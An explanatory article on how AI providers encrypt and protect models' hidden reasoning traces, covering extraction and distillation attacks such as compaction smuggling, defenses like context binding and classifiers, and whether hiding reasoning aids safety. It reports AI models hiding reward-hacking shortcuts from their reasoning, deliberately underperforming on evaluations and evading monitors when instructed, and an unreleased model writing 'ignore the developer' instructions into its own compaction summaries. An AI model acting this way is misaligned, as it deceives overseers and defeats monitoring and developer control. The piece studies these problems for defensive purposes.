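The simplest defense is for the provider to keep the reasoning trace on its own server and give the customer's program only a reference number. When the program sends the number back, the server looks up the trace and checks that it belongs to the same account. A published log would then contain a number that is useless to strangers, and the 64 otherwise hidden private items that Panfilov's group decoded would not have leaked.

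OpenAI already offers this to customers who let it store their responses, but the arrangement limits what they can do with a conversation. In the forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer complained that some background jobs only worked with stored responses, and that OpenAI no longer provided encrypted reasoning for stored responses. As a result, the developer could no longer move a conversation to another project halfway through or resume it after 30 days.

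Customers with a zero data retention agreement can't use this defense. A law firm might sign one because it isn't allowed to leave client details on another company's computers, and a reasoning trace can repeat those details. Deleting each trace after use would make the model start its reasoning over on the next request.

Storage alone would not have fixed the flaw that Xint found. The server would still have had to pass Sol's reasoning to the compaction step, and a cheaper model could still have read the result if the server had let that model continue the conversation.

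### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Context binding lets customers keep the encrypted item but makes it unusable outside its original context. Panfilov and colleagues point out that providers could have allowed decryption only in the same conversation and by the same model, but most chose broad compatibility, which was simpler. They propose both cryptographic changes and changes to the wider system to secure reasoning that customers store themselves, so they evidently don't think providers have to move it all back to their own servers.

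A server can check the conversation without keeping a copy of it. The associated data can include a fingerprint of all the text before the trace, which is a short string that changes if any character of that text changes. The server recomputes the fingerprint from the messages the customer's program resends. Customers can therefore have both context binding and zero data retention.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now enforce rules that do this. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI drops all reasoning that follows an edited message. OpenAI's guide to the model warned developers about the change, as *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) noted the day after the model came out.

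Anthropic introduced its version with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, the check covers the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and every message before the trace. If any of these has changed, the API returns an error or drops the reasoning, whichever the developer has chosen. By default, the check applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Existing customers therefore don't have to rewrite working software, but the check still affects distillers, who constantly need new accounts because Anthropic keeps closing their old ones.

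Anthropic has also restricted the use of reasoning traces from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the organization that made the original request, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the company's defenses. This protects people who publish their logs, since a stranger can no longer have the server decrypt the traces in them.

With binding, an agent can lose its earlier reasoning when developers edit a conversation's history. If an agent reads a long file at step 3 and its program cuts the file from the history at step 40 to save tokens, the agent loses its reasoning from steps 4 to 40. OpenAI's documentation warns of the same loss when a program replaces old messages with a summary, shortens a tool's results or changes settings partway through, according to 日本時事新聞. The model then has to think again, which takes time, costs money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding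 to the history without rewriting it.

But developers eventually have to shorten a long conversation. They lose the reasoning that came after the change if they do this themselves, but keep it if they use OpenAI's compaction. OpenAI's new rule therefore pushes developers toward the feature that leaked, so more of them will depend on a fix that OpenAI has not explained.

Strict binding would have interfered with Xint's test because the researchers gave the compaction step Sol's reasoning without the puzzle. But it doesn't solve the underlying problem, because in an unedited conversation the compaction step is supposed to receive the reasoning, and binding doesn't affect what that step then writes.

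### Choosing which models may read it

Limiting which models may read a trace stops attackers from using a weakly protected model to read a better-protected one's reasoning. Each Claude model can read its own reasoning and that of a fixed set of other models. For example, Fable 5.1 can read Claude Opus 5's reasoning, but Opus 5 can't read Fable 5.1's. This restriction applies to every account, unlike the check for edited messages. It resembles the protection that Panfilov's group found around Fable 5 in July. OpenAI likewise stops older, less protected models from reading newer models' reasoning.

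Customers who switch models in the middle of a task lose out. A developer might have an expensive model plan a piece of software and a cheaper one write it. The cheaper model can still read the plan, but not the reasoning behind it, so it may waste time on an approach the first model had already rejected. The same can happen when the provider automatically reroutes a conversation, which Panfilov and colleagues mention as another use of broad compatibility. Anthropic's API drops unreadable reasoning without an error message, so a developer who doesn't know the rule might notice only that the results have got worse.

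Of all the defenses, information flow control most directly addresses the gap Xint found. Under this approach, whatever a program makes from secret data inherits the restrictions on that data. If OpenAI's August rule had applied the restrictions on Sol's reasoning to compaction items made from it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could not have read those items.

The drawback is that nearly everything in a conversation comes from the reasoning, including the answer. If the restrictions applied to everything the model made from its reasoning, customers would get nothing for their money. The provider has to exempt visible answers but not compaction items, so OpenAI could restrict compaction items without hiding anything customers can read now. Some customers would no longer be able to continue a compacted conversation on a cheaper model. Reports on the November measures describe new limits only for reasoning,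 so it is unclear whether the limits also cover compaction items.

### Refusals and filters

Providers have to control what is in any text they send to customers. OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, partly by training them on past attacks that worked. The models must still explain their answers when asked, and the two kinds of request overlap. A student who asks for every step of a proof wants much of what the hidden reasoning contains, and a model that refuses too readily would tutor that student poorly.

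Training a model to refuse is harder for compaction, because copying important text is close to the model's job. A programmer may reasonably ask it to keep every detail of an error message, for example. In Xint's test, Sol copied its reasoning during compaction without refusing. Limiting what callers can request during compaction would probably be more reliable than training the model to judge each request.

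OpenAI also uses classifiers, models that check text for signs of a problem. One set checks customers' inputs for extraction attempts, and another checks the model's outputs for leaked reasoning. The output classifiers have an advantage over most content filters because the provider can compare the output with the original reasoning trace. Panfilov and colleagues mention filters that search a model's output for matching passages. A strict comparison catches exact copies but can miss reworded ones, while a looser one will also block legitimate answers that resemble the reasoning.

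Xint got past the classifiers OpenAI had at the time. To catch such a leak early, OpenAI would have to compare the compaction step's output with the reasoning before encrypting that output. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it now does this.

Filters also make mistakes. Anthropic has a two-stage classifier on its main commercial models and says that it wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That sounds negligible, but agents make a lot of requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and each mistake were independent of the others, an agent making 185 requests would have a

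1 − 0.999^185 ≈ 17%

chance of at least one wrongful stop. In practice, the mistakes probably cluster in a few kinds of work, so most customers would never see one and a few would see many. OpenAI's November statement gives no comparable figure, according to 日本時事新聞, so outsiders can't judge how often its filters disrupt honest work.

Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On September 24, it resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts for one success now pays for all of them, but honest customers also pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake.

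### Watching accounts

Training a model takes thousands of traces, so providers also look for groups of accounts that behave alike. OpenAI detected several distillation campaigns in 2026 and acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). The pace rose considerably over the summer. OpenAI shares the signs it finds with other AI companies, which is useful because distillers often target several of them.

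Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Closing accounts costs the provider money. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and calls the lost revenue meaningful. At Claude Haiku 4.5's input price, the lowest rate in the estimate by Panfilov and colleagues, every trillion tokens would bring in $1 million. Anthropic admits that the incentives are wrong, because defenses are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

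Anthropic trained student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 to show why this is worth doing. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summarized traces. As in OpenAI's experiment, the reported comparison leaves out reconstructed traces, so the 8.6-point difference probably overstates the gain.

OpenAI also changed its usage policies on November 20. They now explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by people who don't train models themselves. Services that resell direct access to OpenAI's models need advance approval, but companies that only build a model into their own product do not. The approval rule evidently targets the proxy services that distillers use.

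The ban on extraction may conflict with OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which pays researchers for finding leaks of reasoning. 日本時事新聞 mentions no exception for security research. If there is none, a researcher who takes part in the bounty could be breaking the usage policies.

Monitoring would probably not have caught Xint, because its test needed few requests and its agents already used compaction every day. It could have caught someone using the flaw to collect traces in bulk, if OpenAI was looking for unusual compactions.

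### What the companies measured

OpenAI's November statement also includes results from an internal test in which six AI models played the attacker. The models changed their approach according to how the target responded, and had only the information an outside customer would have. 日本時事新聞 and webindia123 give the same average success rates. The last column of the table applies these rates to 16,000 attempts, the number of suspicious prompts OpenAI counted over two days in July.

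| Reasoning from | Target | Success rate | Traces from 16,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier request | GPT-6 Astra | 54.0% | 8,640 |
| An earlier request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.2% | 32 |
| The current request | GPT-6 Astra | 22.9% | 3,664 |
| The current request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.9% | 144 |

The improvement is large, but it can't be attributed to any one defense because the two targets differ in both model and safeguards. The figures for GPT-6 Astra reflect the safeguards it had at release. OpenAI has since begun adding some of the newer defenses to it.

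The success rate fell by a factor of 270 for earlier requests but only 25 for the current request, so the current request, once the harder target, is now the easier one. A possible reason, based on Xint's argument, is that a server can refuse to decrypt reasoning from an earlier request if something about the conversation has changed, but a model always has access to its current reasoning while it writes the answer. For the current request, the provider has to rely mostly on refusals and filters.

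At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker would need about 5 million attempts to collect 10,000 traces. If each account made only four attempts, the average in July, that would take 1.25 million accounts. Refusals and filters help OpenAI's account monitoring because they force attackers to send many more suspicious requests.

But this calculation uses an average, and a real attacker would look for the best technique and repeat it, as one lab did to Anthropic. The 0.2% average could include a technique that succeeds much more often on one kind of task, but the news reports don't break the results down by attacker or technique.

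Neither these two reports nor O'Shei's summary lists compaction among the cases tested. 日本時事新聞 mentions OpenAI's compaction feature only as the recommended way to shorten a conversation. If the attacking models could only send ordinary requests, the 0.2% doesn't cover attacks that use compaction. OpenAI advises other developers to record every successful attack and retry them all whenever they update their defenses. If OpenAI follows its own advice, compaction smuggling should now be one of its regular tests.

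Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, estimates from real traffic that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data, and calls this early evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the claim more specifically, as a drop in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract.

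A count of actual thefts reflects what real attackers do with money at stake, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes. If a lab switched to a method Anthropic had not yet noticed, the count would fall just as if the lab had given up. Even after a 99% reduction, a lab that would have collected a million traces would still get 10,000.

Google's changes are much harder to assess. The attack by Panfilov's group had stopped working on Gemini by August, but there seems to be no public account of how Google blocked it or how well its current defenses work. Anthropic warns that distillers will move to whichever models have the weakest protection, so Google's defenses matter to its competitors too.

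## What are the arguments for and against hiding reasoning?

All of these defenses burden honest customers in some way, and none would be needed if providers showed their models' reasoning to everyone. OpenAI has commercial reasons to hide the reasoning, but it also argues that secrecy makes AI safer.

### Skills without safeguards

In its November statement, OpenAI treats distillation as a safety issue because a student model can acquire dangerous skills without the original's restraints. 日本時事新聞 gives two of the company's examples. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps attackers as well as the people who fix them, and a model that assists with biology research could help someone trying to make a harmful pathogen.

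The first example describes something OpenAI already sells. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and can make it more cautious with users the company considers high-risk. A student model might learn some of the refusals along with the skills, but it can't acquire OpenAI's knowledge of who the risky users are, or its filters and account bans, because these are on OpenAI's servers.

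CNAS makes a similar argument about national security. It reports that the Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. It also warns about what hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has broken into American infrastructure, could do with Chinese models that matched the best American ones.

These are good reasons to care who has capable models, but weaker reasons to hide reasoning in particular. *The distillation panic*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, points out that labs use other companies' models at many stages of training, for example to write sample answers, compare answers or check results. Most of these uses don't require a reasoning trace, and with so many stages it is hard to tell what any one teacher model contributed. OpenAI evidently worries about these uses too, since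 its new usage policies forbid customers from using its models to grade or select training data for a competing model.

Hiding reasoning therefore slows the spread of dangerous skills only to the extent that traces provide more than answers and summaries do. In the published experiments, the added benefit of traces ranged from almost nothing in mathematics to 8 or 10 points in cybersecurity. Other measures might slow the spread more. OpenAI itself supports tighter controls on chip exports and a law that would let the US government sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities.

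### Why labs leave the reasoning alone

Traces can also contain harmful material even when the answer is safe to show anyone, as in an example from Claude that Panfilov and colleagues published. They add that a trace may expose how a model decides what to refuse, which would help people get around its refusals.

A provider that wanted to show traces would have to deal with such material, but labs are reluctant to train it out of the reasoning. They read traces to find out whether a model is cheating or planning something it shouldn't, and a model punished for writing down a bad plan may stop writing it down but still carry it out.

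OpenAI gave this reason in 2024, in the post that introduced o1, its first reasoning model. Green mentions the post in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chain of thought, so it did not want to train it to comply with company policy or please users. It also didn't want to show users a chain of thought that hadn't been trained this way. It listed competitive advantage as another reason.

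Google later penalized a model's reasoning by accident, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without really doing the task, for example by writing a program that does nothing but pass the tests.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

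Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would have been cheating more, and monitoring would have become much less useful.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept using such words about as often as before, so the penalty is the most likely cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the percentages could be quite different for a larger one.

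### Would showing traces create the same pressure?

Google's penalty changed the model because it was applied during training. Showing a trace to a customer doesn't change the model, so a provider could in principle publish every trace without altering the reasoning.

Customers would complain about visible reasoning. Someone who had paid for a thousand tokens of Sol's clipped English might reasonably ask for full sentences, and a trace in which the model considered something ugly before rejecting it could end up in a newspaper. The provider would then be tempted to train the model to write more presentable traces.

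DeepSeek, which publishes R1's traces, gave in to a mild form of this temptation by adjusting the model's reasoning to suit readers. The company's 2025 paper on R1 explains that the model tended to mix languages while it reasoned, so DeepSeek rewarded it for sticking to one. The traces became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. The reward applied to the language of the reasoning, not to what the model was planning.

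Even without such training, a model might write its reasoning differently if it expects an audience. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and that Astra is less likely to include anything incriminating. Cheng reports that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability. A model with this ability could leave things out if it expected users to read its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from users doesn't prevent it from doing the same if it expects its developer to read it.

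OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to evade its monitors. The model deliberately did badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that it had mostly instructed the model to do this, and that Astra respects safety restrictions better than Sol overall. Still, it concludes that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI hid both models' reasoning from customers, so hiding reasoning evidently isn't enough to keep it informative.

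The monitoring argument for hiding reasoning is sound but limited, because it is mainly about what to train on. Secrecy makes it easier for a company to avoid training on the reasoning, since nobody outside can complain about what it contains. But a company with enough discipline could show the reasoning and still not train on it when people complained.

### What customers lose

O'Shei thinks hiding reasoning should not become the default, because users pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what a complex agent did. O'Shei concedes that a chain of thought isn't always reliable, but says the first sign of an agent going wrong often appears there, and that without it a bad process runs longer before anyone notices.

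Payment is the weaker part of this complaint, since people also pay lawyers by the hour without reading their notes. But a client can ask what the lawyer did in those hours, whereas OpenAI's customers have to trust the reported number of reasoning tokens. Xint could spot the GhostCompact billing error because it knew how much text it had sent. Customers can't see how long the hidden reasoning is, so they can only check that the encrypted item is roughly the right size.

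The complaint about agents is stronger. Suppose an agent asks the developer's program to delete a folder. The encrypted reasoning behind the request arrives with it, before anything is deleted. If the program could read that reasoning, it could check whether the user had asked for the deletion or the agent had misunderstood something, and stop in the second case. Without the reasoning, the program has only the command, the visible conversation and perhaps a summary, and a mistaken command can look exactly like a correct one.

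Even without the reasoning, developers can see every tool the agent uses and can require a person's approval before it deletes anything. This is safer than relying on the reasoning, because even at the start of Google's training run, the model left about one in nine of its shortcuts out of its reasoning. But constant approvals defeat the purpose of an agent that works alone, and they don't show why something went wrong.

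The best evidence for O'Shei's view is how OpenAI treats its own agents. When Astra and similar models work inside the company, OpenAI monitors the full record of their work, including the chain of thought. It calls preserving its ability to do this a core goal of its research. A bank or a hospital could reasonably want to see the reasoning of the agents it uses, too.

OpenAI can answer that it monitors the model on customers' behalf. It checks all the tool-using work Astra does for outside customers for signs of misaligned behavior, which takes significant computing power. This protects customers, most of whom would probably not monitor as well themselves. But OpenAI doesn't know every customer's business. An agent that mistakenly deletes last year's invoices as duplicates may look well behaved to a monitor that has no information showing they were the only copies.

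Customers also have to store text they cannot read, which may contain private details, as some of the logs that Panfilov's group decoded did. Green pointed out in May that if OpenAI uses a single key for everyone, all customers' reasoning is only as safe as that key. That includes customers with a zero data retention agreement, who chose not to leave their data with OpenAI but still depend on it to keep their files secret.

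### Instructions in a compaction summary

The case Mascellino described is a better argument for inspection than any of these. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote unauthorized instructions into its own compaction summaries, such as to ignore the developer.

If a released model did this, the developer would store the instruction inside a compaction item and send it back with every request. The instruction wouldn't appear in the visible conversation, so the developer would notice only that the agent had stopped doing what it was told, and might spend days looking for a fault in their own program.

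OpenAI noticed the problem during training, when it could read the summaries. No known case involves a customer, and OpenAI may now check compaction items for such instructions. But customers would have to trust it to do so, because only OpenAI has the key.

OpenAI also has less reason to hide a good compaction summary than a trace. The summary needs to record facts such as which files the agent has changed and what the user has decided, which would do little to help train a rival's model. If it contained only such facts, OpenAI could let customers read it and still use a tag to reject altered copies. At present this would be risky, because a compaction item can also contain reasoning. In Xint's test, Sol put what was apparently its whole trace into one, and Xint would not have needed a second model to extract the trace if the item had been readable.

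### Partial access

As a compromise, OpenAI already offers summaries of the reasoning. Their best feature is that a separate summarizer writes them. OpenAI can avoid Google's problem by training the summarizer to be clear and to leave out harmful material, without putting any pressure on the model that does the reasoning.

But customers can't check a summary against the trace, and some summaries are wrong, like GPT-5.4 mini's for the vector problem. A summary also can't include a shortcut that isn't in the trace. Someone who could read both could measure how often summaries leave out something important, such as an agent's doubts about an instruction. OpenAI could publish that figure, but customers would have more reason to believe one from outside the company.

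OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that independent assessors help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. In November 2026, the company announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

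Each assessor agrees with OpenAI on the scope of its work, which may or may not include reading hidden reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could read GPT-5's reasoning traces when it tested that model in 2025. But OpenAI regards its models' reasoning as proprietary, so assessors who find something worrying in a trace may not be free to quote it.

Assessors can find out whether a model tends to hide what it is doing, or whether its traces are becoming less informative, but they can't explain to a particular company why its agent deleted the invoices. OpenAI could help by decrypting individual items after an accident, much as investigators read a flight recorder. The customer already has the item, and its tag would show whether anyone had changed it.

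This would reveal very little, because an investigation needs only a few traces, while distillation needs thousands. OpenAI would still have to check who was asking, because a distiller with thousands of accounts could report an accident from each one.
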